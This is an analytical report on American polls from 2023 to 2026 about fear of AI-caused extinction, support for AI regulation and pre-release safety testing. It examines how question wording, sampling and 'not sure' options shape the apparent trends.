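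Combining surveys gives a firmer answer. The two low results average 36.5%, and the two that followed average 44%, a difference of 7.5 points. If the March sample was about the usual size, the margin of error is about 2.8 points for each average and about 4 points for the difference. Grouping surveys after seeing the figures exaggerates the difference a little, because it tends to put the lowest results together, but a gap of nearly twice the margin is hard to dismiss.

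The three-point drop during 2023 is just within the margin of error, but the other answers suggest that some people had become less worried by then. The share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% in April to 23% in November, more than chance would explain. By spring 2026 it was back to 16%.

### Could the polls themselves have produced the dip?

The first April poll had three questions, and the one about extinction came last. The first two were about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents supported a pause. The pause question quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that these earlier questions would frighten people into saying they were concerned.

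YouGov designed its second April poll to test whether the earlier questions had affected the first result. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. It also began by asking how likely each of nine possible causes was to end humanity, and the 10% of people who said extinction by AI was impossible skipped the question about concern. The share who were concerned was still 46%. Another company, Conjointly, got similar results. YouGov changed several things at once, so two effects could have cancelled each other out, but the second poll showed that the first result did not depend on having those questions before it.

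The second poll covered adult citizens, the same population as YouGov's 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the first covered all adults. Non-citizens make up less than a tenth of American adults, so excluding them could not have lowered the figure by ten points, even if all of them had been concerned.

The change in survey length is harder to rule out as a cause. The first and third results come from very short polls, and the later ones from long surveys about AI. In spring 2026, the extinction question was the last of 30 that YouGov published, after items on deepfakes, harmful weapons and the use of deadly force by military AI. Thinking for several minutes about what could go wrong might make people more fearful, but it might also make extinction seem remote compared with dangers that are easier to picture. In that case, the longer surveys could have caused part of the fall.

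The second April poll also helps here because it was longer than the first. Concern fell by ten points between that poll and late 2024, which is more than the margin of error for the change, √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. But the questionnaires still differed: the April one covered several ways that humanity might end, while the later one was mostly about AI. This is less of a problem for the recovery, because YouGov repeated many of the same questions about AI in March 2025, June 2025 and spring 2026. Concern about extinction was higher in the last two surveys than in March 2025.

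YouGov also changed its weighting between April 2023 and 2026, raising Republicans from 28% to 33% of the sample and lowering Democrats from 33% to 31%. In 2023 the shares of liberals and conservatives who were fearful differed by only three points, so moving 5% of the sample from one group to the other would change the total by a fraction of a point.

The remaining possible explanation, a single odd sample, would not produce this pattern. The June 2025 respondents may have been unusually gloomy, but concern about extinction was at least as high the following spring. The late 2024 respondents were unusually relaxed about AI's effects on society, but by March 2025 that measure had already risen six points, while concern about extinction had moved by only one.

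### Why Quinnipiac's 73% is not a rise

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 25% were not. That looks like a 30-point rise from YouGov's 43% in June 2025.

YouGov's question sets a much higher bar for concern than Quinnipiac's. It covers only worry that AI will actually end the human race, while Quinnipiac's covers worry that some future system might endanger human survival, which someone can feel even if they expect humanity to survive.

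The surveys also treat uncertainty differently. In spring 2026, 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding these respondents raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% (45/83) and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74% (73/98), which narrows the gap between the two polls by more than a quarter. Quinnipiac also uses a probability sample, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel.

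In 2023, questions that were easy to agree with already drew responses similar to Quinnipiac's. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station report from August, describes a YouGov survey of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Because that question was about belief and Quinnipiac's is about concern, comparing them cannot show that nothing changed, but it does make it very doubtful that a result as high as Quinnipiac's 73% was new.

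Fear that AI could end humanity may still have risen somewhat. Quinnipiac polled soon after warnings about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and YouGov's latest national figure is about six months older. However, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. If fear for human survival rose sharply over those months, it did not visibly affect that judgement.

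It is also unclear how many of the 73% had in mind AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The experts who signed the 2023 extinction statement did not specify a cause either. The cause matters for government policy because preventing misuse requires different rules from keeping AI systems under control.

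### Being concerned and thinking it likely

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in any poll about extinction. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people might take YouGov's question to be about how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Nearly everyone would agree that the end of humanity would be bad, so a person could answer "somewhat concerned" while thinking it very unlikely.

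In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults online and asked separately about daily worry over AI and about human extinction. After weighting the responses to be nationally representative, it estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. It also found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years.

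YouGov asked in the same month how likely AI was to end the human race, without setting a deadline, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in a thousand years could truthfully answer "likely" to YouGov and "not at all likely" to Rethink Priorities. The gap between 44% and 9% may therefore reflect little real disagreement about the danger.

Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish. It asked them to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap may mean that some people held back, or that they overestimated how worried others were.

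Later polls on likelihood used still other wordings. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covered one that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025. In mid-2026, 27% of registered voters told The Argument, an online magazine, that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

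Differences in wording are far more likely than changes in opinion to explain why these results rise, fall within eight months and then rise again over a summer. The word "risk" is especially ambiguous, since a 5% chance of extinction is an enormous risk but also an unlikely event. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which was published on the same day as the Express Tribune's article and apparently covers the same poll, goes further and describes people who see a risk as afraid. None of these results on likelihood can show whether fear dipped in 2024.

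### AI beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

The public ranked AI below the dangers that the extinction statement listed alongside it. YouGov's second April poll asked about nine threats. Its August 2025 survey had people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and did not include the question about concern. YouGov published the ranking by concern and the 2025 results, and 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023) gives the full ranking by likelihood.

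| Threat | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Very or somewhat likely, April 2023 | Among up to three likeliest causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 70% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 44% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 50% | 22% |

More people were concerned about AI than about an asteroid, but more thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity. So concern must depend on more than how likely people think a threat is. Perhaps they expect AI to arrive sooner, or think someone could still do something about it.

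AI drops much further when people have to choose one threat. In the month when 46% of Americans said AI concerned them, Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, and only 4% chose AI. That was the lowest share among the five specific threats offered. Nuclear war got 42%, and a pandemic, the next lowest, got 8%.

YouGov has also repeated its pick-up-to-three question. About 17% of respondents picked AI in 2023, and 16% did in August 2025. This is consistent with the main series, which had recovered to its November 2023 level by that summer. But the two polls were taken before and after the low point in the main series, so they can't show whether fear dipped in between.

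The longer list of threats also shows that these polls probably overstate the absolute level of concern. In April 2023, 25% of YouGov's respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten said the same about all nine threats. Some of them may have been generally anxious, but others were probably clicking "concerned" without much thought, which is a known weakness of opt-in panels.

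Naming a danger also makes people more likely to worry about it. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned when it then asked about nuclear weapons causing it. This is illogical, because anyone worried about one way for humanity to end should be at least as worried about it ending at all. Something similar may have happened in early 2026, when YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and, a month later, 45% concerned that AI would, although that difference is within the margin of error.

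Both problems affect the estimate of how many people fear extinction more than they affect the trend. YouGov named AI in every survey in its series, and careless respondents were presumably present in all of them. Careless respondents could have caused the dip only if their number had fallen sharply in 2024 and risen again in 2025.

### How strong is the case for a dip?

Fear that AI could end humanity probably fell by late 2024 and rose again by mid-2025. Two consecutive surveys found the lower level, two later ones found a higher level, and no known change in method explains the whole pattern. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the rise than for the fall, because the surveys before and after the rise were more alike.

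All of this evidence comes from one company's opt-in panel, which is a weakness. Gallup's probability samples offer some support, since the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI was also lower in 2024 than in 2023 and had recovered by 2026. But Gallup's figure was still at its low in May 2025, only weeks before YouGov found fear of extinction back at 43%. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows no dip in general worry, which stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 onwards. A probability-sample series on extinction would settle the question, and Quinnipiac could start one by repeating its September question.

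In the available polls, people more familiar with AI were more concerned about extinction, so there is no sign that the dip came from people getting used to AI. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% nationally. Age explains part of these gaps, since younger adults were more fearful and tend to use AI more. Fading news coverage after the alarms of 2023 fits the timing of the dip better than growing familiarity does, though no poll has tested this explanation.

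The share of Americans who said they were concerned about AI ending the human race was lowest around January 2025, but it stayed above a third. By the end of June 2025, it had returned to its level of late November 2023.

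## Did support for regulating AI fall?

People could have stayed worried about AI after 2023 while becoming less supportive of government rules for it, and two Pew results appear to show this. In July 2023, 67% were more concerned that government would not go far enough in regulating AI chatbots than that it would go too far. In August 2024, 58% said the same about regulating AI in general. If support did fall nine points shortly before the federal government abandoned President Biden's rules, that would suggest politicians were following the public.

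### Pew's 67% and 58%

Pew asked different groups different questions, as the wording published with the results shows (Pew Research Center, 2023; Pew Research Center, 2025).

| | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT, out of 5,057 surveyed | All 5,410 adults surveyed |
| Subject | "Chatbots like ChatGPT" | The use of AI in the United States |
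| Government will not go far enough | 67% | 58% |
| Government will go too far | 31% | 21% |
| Not sure | Not offered | 21% |

The "not sure" option probably explains most of the drop. Adding such an option usually reduces the share choosing each of the other answers, and here "not far enough" fell by nine points and "too far" by ten. If Americans had turned against regulation, the share answering "too far" should have risen.

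Leaving out everyone who gave no opinion reverses the trend:

2023: 67 / (67 + 31) ≈ 68% "not far enough"

2024: 58 / (58 + 21) ≈ 73% "not far enough"

This is not good evidence of a rise either. People who would answer "not sure" may pick a side when that option isn't offered, and people may want stricter or looser rules for chatbots than for AI in general.

In 2023, Pew also put the question only to the three-quarters of adults who had heard of ChatGPT. The 67% of them who feared weak regulation were about 50% of all adults (0.67 × 0.75). If Pew had asked everyone, the national figure could have been anywhere from 50%, if nobody in the remaining quarter agreed, to 75%, if they all did. The 2024 figure of 58% is within that range, so the comparison does not show a fall.

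The difference in who answered is easy to miss. Governing (2023) presented the 67% as a share of the survey's respondents and described the subject as generative AI. The text of Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) identified the group correctly, but one of its charts originally described them as employed adults. Pew corrected the chart that October.

No later result settles the matter. Gottfried and colleagues' report on Pew's February 2026 survey gave new figures for confidence in government and companies, but none for this question. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, noted that the 2024 interviews took place before the change of president. A new result would be hard to interpret anyway, because the question asks people what they fear the government will do. Someone whose views on AI rules had not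 changed could fear too little regulation under one president and too much under the next.

### The questions that pollsters repeated

Few pollsters have asked Americans more than once, in the same words, how much AI regulation they want. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked twice whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked twice whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the share of Americans who wanted more regulation in October 2026 with the share ten months earlier.

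Another pair of YouGov results appears in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. The memo gives the 2024 result and the increase from 2023, which together imply 57% for 2023.

| Answer | Earlier result | Later result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: want more regulation of the AI industry | 57% (2023) | 72% (September 2024) | +15 |
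| Quinnipiac University: government not doing enough | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +5 |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | +6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | +2.5 before rounding |

Only YouGov's pair of polls covers the year of Pew's apparent fall, and it shows a 15-point rise, which is more than sampling chance would normally produce. However, Public Citizen describes the 2023 poll only as "similar", so the wording may have changed. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel. The result is therefore better evidence against a fall than for a rise of that size.

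Quinnipiac's two polls are more reliable, since its interviewers asked random telephone samples the same question both times. The five-point rise only just exceeds the roughly 4.7 points needed for statistical significance. Some of the rise came from a drop in the share with no opinion, from 16% to 13%. The share satisfied with the government's efforts also fell, from 15% to 13%. Among people who gave an opinion, "not enough" rose from 82% to 85%.

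The change in Annenberg's surveys could be due to chance, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, and comparing their answers is a more sensitive test. The share of them saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a range from −0.3 to +7.1, which does not quite establish a rise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) therefore describes opinion on regulation as unchanged.

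None of these questions shows support for regulation falling. But none spans 2023 to 2026, and none was asked between September 2024 and April 2025, when Trump won the election, took office and revoked Biden's order. Support could have dipped in those months and recovered. At most, the repeated questions show that demand for regulation probably grew between 2023 and 2024 and did not fall between spring 2025 and autumn 2026.

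Even the later rises may not mean that Americans want stricter rules than they used to. Asking whether the government is doing "enough" measures the gap between what people want and what they think they have. Someone who was content with Biden's order in 2024 could have said "not enough" in 2026 because the order had been revoked, without having changed their mind about AI. This effect is probably limited, as few people follow AI policy closely.

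### Would people say yes to regulating anything?

A common objection to polls like these is that people endorse regulation for almost any industry, because it sounds responsible and requires nothing of them. Some results do look too one-sided to be informative. Public Citizen cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When nearly everyone agrees, the answers don't show who wants a licensing system and who wants a warning label.

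In a 2024 poll, YouGov asked about 40 industries, and the share of people who wanted more regulation was highest for AI. This suggests they weren't merely approving of the word "regulation", because then AI should have scored no higher than the others. The ranking doesn't measure how strict they wanted the rules to be, and people may have wanted more regulation of AI partly because they assumed it had hardly any.

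Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a poll that let people say regulation was already adequate or excessive. In February and March, 65% of adult citizens chose "too little", 26% chose "about the right amount" and 8% chose "too much". Quinnipiac, which offered only "enough" or "not enough", found 74% dissatisfied at about the same time. The polls differed more on satisfaction, with 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents saying the government was doing enough and 34% of Annenberg's saying it had done the right amount or too much. People seem much more likely to express satisfaction when offered more answers, but a clear majority still wants more regulation.

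The Center Square (2026), a news service, reported that in its early June poll 45% of registered voters thought there was too little government regulation of AI, 23% thought the amount was about right, 13% thought there was too much and 18% were not sure. According to Public Citizen, an April 2025 poll by the same news service and polling company found that 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

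This apparent fall of 19 points is no more real than Pew's, because the question changed. In 2025 it was whether the government should regulate AI at all, and in 2026 it was whether the government regulates AI enough. Someone who wants rules and thinks the present ones are adequate would count towards the 64% but not the 45%. If most of the 23% who answered "about right" in 2026 accept that the government has a role, then up to 68% of respondents do (45 + 23), which is close to the 64% in 2025. But some who answered "about right" may have believed that there were no rules and been happy with that, so the match could be a coincidence.

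The Center Square's 45% is also much lower than the 68% that Annenberg found a few weeks later with almost the same three answers. Part of the reason is that only about 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure. Leaving out unsure respondents raises the figures to 56% (45/81) and 69% (68/98), which narrows the gap by about two fifths. The rest may come from differences in wording or in the samples, since The Center Square's poll covered registered voters and Annenberg's covered adult citizens. Mike Noble, whose company ran the poll for The Center Square, said that more people were unsure about this question than about many others and that many had not made up their minds. If he is right, some of the answers in surveys with few unsure respondents may be opinions that people formed on the spot. Even so, voters in his poll who saw too little regulation outnumbered those who saw too much by more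 than three to one.

Later surveys again found majority support for regulation. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October, 76% said the government was doing too little (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month found that most voters wanted the government to write new rules, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Neither survey repeated an earlier question, so the 76% is not evidence that support rose eight points after Annenberg's summer survey.

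Pollsters can also ask people to weigh regulation against innovation. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 80% wanted rules to put protecting the public interest first and 19% wanted them to put innovation first. That choice is easy, since hardly anyone opposes the public interest. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a harder choice, given to 5,154 adults in an opt-in survey in July 2026. In that survey, 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support is therefore lower when the question specifies strict rules and states a benefit of the alternative, but it is still more than twice as high as opposition.

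People who like AI also want more regulation, though by smaller margins than people who are more pessimistic about it. In the first of its 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while only 4% said it had done too much. This group had 84 people, so the 43% could easily be off by more than ten points. Among the 420 people who expected equally positive and negative effects, 57% said "too little".

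### Wanting rules and trusting the government to make them

Most Americans doubt that their government would regulate AI effectively. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 62% had little or no confidence that it would, while 29% had at least some, including 7% who had "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Gottfried and colleagues found that the share with little or no confidence had risen to 67% by February 2026. With more than 5,000 people in each survey, that five-point rise is about twice what chance would explain. Democrats lost confidence after the change of president while Republicans gained some, so the rise probably has more to do with who was in power than with AI.

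Fox News has a longer series, which shows less change. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 39% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, and concludes that doubt had increased. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* calls the same view "largely consistent since 2023", which is more accurate because the 3-point drop is probably not statistically significant. It would have to exceed about 4 points if both polls had margins of error of about 3 points, which is usual for Fox News polls of 1,000 voters.

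Wording can affect trust even more than it affects support for rules. In March 2025, between its two surveys on confidence, Pew asked whether people trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 47% had little or no trust and 44% had at least some. The 47% is not directly comparable with the 62% and 67% who expressed distrust in the earlier and later surveys, because the March question named the country instead of its government. The March survey also asked about the European Union and China, which may have made the United States look better by comparison. Some people may also have given Trump the benefit of the doubt when he first took office.

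Distrust could increase the measured demand for rules in two ways. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to want them supervised, even if they have a low opinion of the supervisor. In the Southern California survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin describe this distrust of companies as a key predictor of wanting regulation. Distrust of the government can also raise the figures directly, because people who say it is "not doing enough" are criticising it as well as asking for rules. Some of the 74% in Quinnipiac's survey may have been expressing general dissatisfaction with the government.

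But distrust could also reduce demand for regulation. Someone who expects officials to write clumsy rules, or companies to write the rules for them, may prefer no rules. Annenberg's results show a faint sign of this. Of the people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 12% said the government had done too much to regulate AI, compared with 6% of those who expected a somewhat negative impact. The 12% may distrust both AI and the government, but the groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

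Many people want more regulation from a government they doubt. In Pew's 2024 survey, 58% of adults feared that regulation would not go far enough and 62% lacked confidence in the government. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have held both views. Quinnipiac's 74% on regulation and Pew's 67% on confidence, from early 2026, put the minimum at 41%, if both samples represented the public accurately. The higher minimum does not prove that more people held both views, because Pew and Quinnipiac asked different questions about regulation.

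Party differences suggest that distrust of the government doesn't always affect support for regulation in the same way. In 2024 Republicans had less confidence in the government than Democrats and were also less worried about weak regulation. In 2026 Democrats had less confidence and were more likely to say the government had done too little. The effect may depend on whether people expect a government they dislike to overreach or to neglect its job.

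An AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Yet in Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure.

These views are compatible if many people want public regulation that politicians don't run. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. Another 17% said they trusted none of the bodies listed, about a quarter of the share who lacked confidence in the government in Pew's survey that year.

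## Did support for safety testing fall?

Americans could have still wanted AI regulated but lost interest in safety testing, which was central to the Biden order that Trump revoked. Pollsters have asked about testing many times since 2023, but they have almost always worded the question differently. Two University of Maryland surveys come closest to repeating a question, one conducted before Governor Newsom's veto and the other after Trump revoked the order.

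### The Maryland surveys

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 for its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Both times it asked about requiring new AI programs to pass a test before being used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Support was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support for government audits of programs already in use went from 77% to 78%.

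The group gives a margin of error of 3 points for 2025 and at most 1.8 points for 2024:

margin of the change = √(3.0² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.5 points

The true change in support for testing could therefore range from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.5. That range is too narrow, because the 2025 respondents came from opt-in panels and the two samples came from different suppliers. The 2025 sample also included people who were not registered to vote, and it seems to have been slightly less supportive of new rules in general. Support for banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements fell from 84% to 80%, and support for a treaty against weapons that fire without human control fell from 81% to 74%. If the change of sample slightly lowered support on every question, support for testing did better than the measured change.

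Respondents also had to consider objections before they answered. In 2025, 60% found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation and raise prices, and 69% found it convincing that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests. More people, 77% to 84%, found the arguments in favour convincing. In the questionnaire, published as the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Only 70% rated it above 5, so at least nine points of the 79% final support must have come from people who found the proposal tolerable at best.

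The main limitation is that the proposed tests would check software for bias, privacy, security and compliance with the law. Someone who wants a bank's lending program checked for bias may have no opinion on whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon. The Maryland surveys are good evidence that Americans did not turn against testing as a way of regulating AI, but only indirect evidence about the kind of testing that governments promised in 2023.

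### Gallup's survey of spring 2025

Gallup asked about AI more broadly and surveyed a probability sample. Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Most respondents also wanted the United States to lead, with 79% saying it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others.

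The word "maintain" may have raised the 80%, because it implies that rules already exist and that the alternative is to remove them. Trump had already revoked the main federal rules by then. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so people could have chosen the same answer whether they worried about dangerous models or stolen personal data. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

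Of these adults, 97% wanted AI safety rules of some kind, but they disagreed about who should write them. Some 54% chose the government, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and 16% would let each company write its own.

Asked who should test AI models before release, 72% said independent experts, 48% said the government and 37% said each company. Many people chose more than one. Biden's order had relied largely on companies to test their own models and report the results, which was the least popular option. Support for testing therefore did not necessarily mean support for the policy that Trump ended.

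Gallup and its partner ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) presents its findings on AI use, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new figures on rules or testers, which would have provided the first trend on testing from a probability sample. It describes trust in AI as low and largely unchanged. In 2025, 56% of those who favoured speed trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 30% of those who favoured keeping rules. A big shift towards speed would probably have come with more trust, so the lack of a rise in trust is weak evidence against such a shift.

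### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, has polled voters about frontier AI since July 2023. It promised to "advocate for a cautious approach" in the release announcing its launch, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Its polls are the longest-running series available on testing and closely related rules, but the questions kept changing.

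| Dates | Respondents | Proposal or choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Advanced models must demonstrate that they are safe before release | 65% | 11% |
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Licences for developers, safety evaluations and independent audits | 64% | 13% |
| 13 December 2023 | 1,222 voters | Test all models before release for use in making biological weapons | 67% | – |
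| 1–5 June 2024 | 1,481 voters | Mandatory safety measures, with release only after a government board certifies the model | 80% | – |
| 17–21 January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts | Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 81% | 8% |
| 2–8 February 2026 | 3,969 likely voters in eight states | Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 81% | 6% |
| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
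| 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies must conduct safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |

The best match across the whole period is between two AI Policy Institute polls that asked about requirements on developers before they release an advanced model. Support was 65% in *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards* and 71% in *AI Toplines* (2026). Opposition also rose, by two points, because fewer people gave no opinion in 2026. Among those who took a side, support was about 85% both times (65/76 and 71/84).

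These results show no sign of a fall, but the polls differ too much to establish a trend. The 2023 proposal would have required developers to show that a model was safe, while the 2026 bill would only have required them to test it, which is easier to support. The institute also gave its 2026 respondents an argument for and an argument against the bill, and it had switched from YouGov to panels supplied by Cint. These changes could have hidden a modest rise or fall in support.

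Public opinion on guardrails versus no regulation seems to have stayed the same through 2026. However, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covered only places with close congressional races, while the June poll was national. The three-point difference is within the margin of error, and all three results date from long after the federal government changed its policy.

The 80% from June 2024 is not comparable with the 78% from June 2026. In 2024 respondents considered four approaches, including a pause, and the preferred one involved a government board with power over each release. AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* describes this as a forced choice but also reports that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. The two figures total more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of a single choice. In the same poll, only 63% favoured required testing and evaluation when the institute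 presented it among several priorities from a Senate plan. The institute's December 2023 question covered only biological weapons and has no later equivalent.

One of the institute's figures did drop. The share of voters mainly concerned about AI fell from 62% in July 2023 to 56% in June 2026, and the share mainly excited fell from 21% to 18%. But 19% chose "totally neutral" in 2026, while only 17% were neither mainly concerned nor mainly excited in 2023. Among voters who were one or the other, 75% were concerned in 2023 and 76% in 2026.

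### Three descriptions of one California bill

The polls on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, show most clearly how far wording can move support for safety rules. Three polls described the bill to California voters in the summer of 2024.

| Date | Pollster | What voters read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI Policy Institute | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
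| 9–12 August | Bold Decision | A new state agency, heavy fines for small startups, and companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) began by mentioning safety tests and catastrophes, and the argument it gave for the bill mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. The August question, which Rosenblatt (2024) prints in full in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, did not mention safety tests, referred to "orders from state bureaucrats" and gave no argument for the bill. Voters were reacting to different descriptions of a law that most of them probably knew little about, so the 31-point fall in measured support in one month and the 34-point rise in the next did not reflect changes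 of that size in opinion.

The September wording is the most credible of the three because the institute wrote it with an opponent, Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that after voters read further arguments from each side, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the question named prominent people and groups on both sides, the split was 48% to 33%. Support was therefore fairly soft, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two weeks before the veto.

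### How polls in 2026 reached 80% and 90%

In spring 2026 the White House began to consider testing frontier models before release, and several organisations polled on the idea. Support was highest when the question did not mention any cost.

The Institute for Family Studies, a family policy think tank, surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov on 7 May. It found that 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. The institute titled its findings *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, though rounding alone means that the ratio in the sample could have been anywhere from 18 to nearly 24 to one. When the institute asked about testing for national security without mentioning the White House, 88% were in favor, so the mention of the White House does not explain the high support.

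Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one. Verasight reported only degrees of support or opposition on the review question, with nobody unsure. When asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% the company, and 35% were not sure. Many of the 89% probably do not hold their view very firmly.

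Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing for the most advanced AI systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12% wanted no testing standards. These options were reasonably fair, but the earlier questions were leading. Respondents had just considered whether terrorists and hostile governments could use AI to harm Americans, and had read that Trump was considering government tests and wanted safeguards. A later question in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) offered a choice between a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, and "neither". The 91% who picked one of the two strict options are not surprising, because the question offered no milder form of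 oversight.

The group had a stake in the answers. Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* that it had written to the White House that same week to recommend mandatory testing. An advocacy group can get a useful number without falsifying anything by choosing which risks to mention, what alternative to offer and which result to put in the headline. Bold Decision's poll in California leaned just as heavily the other way.

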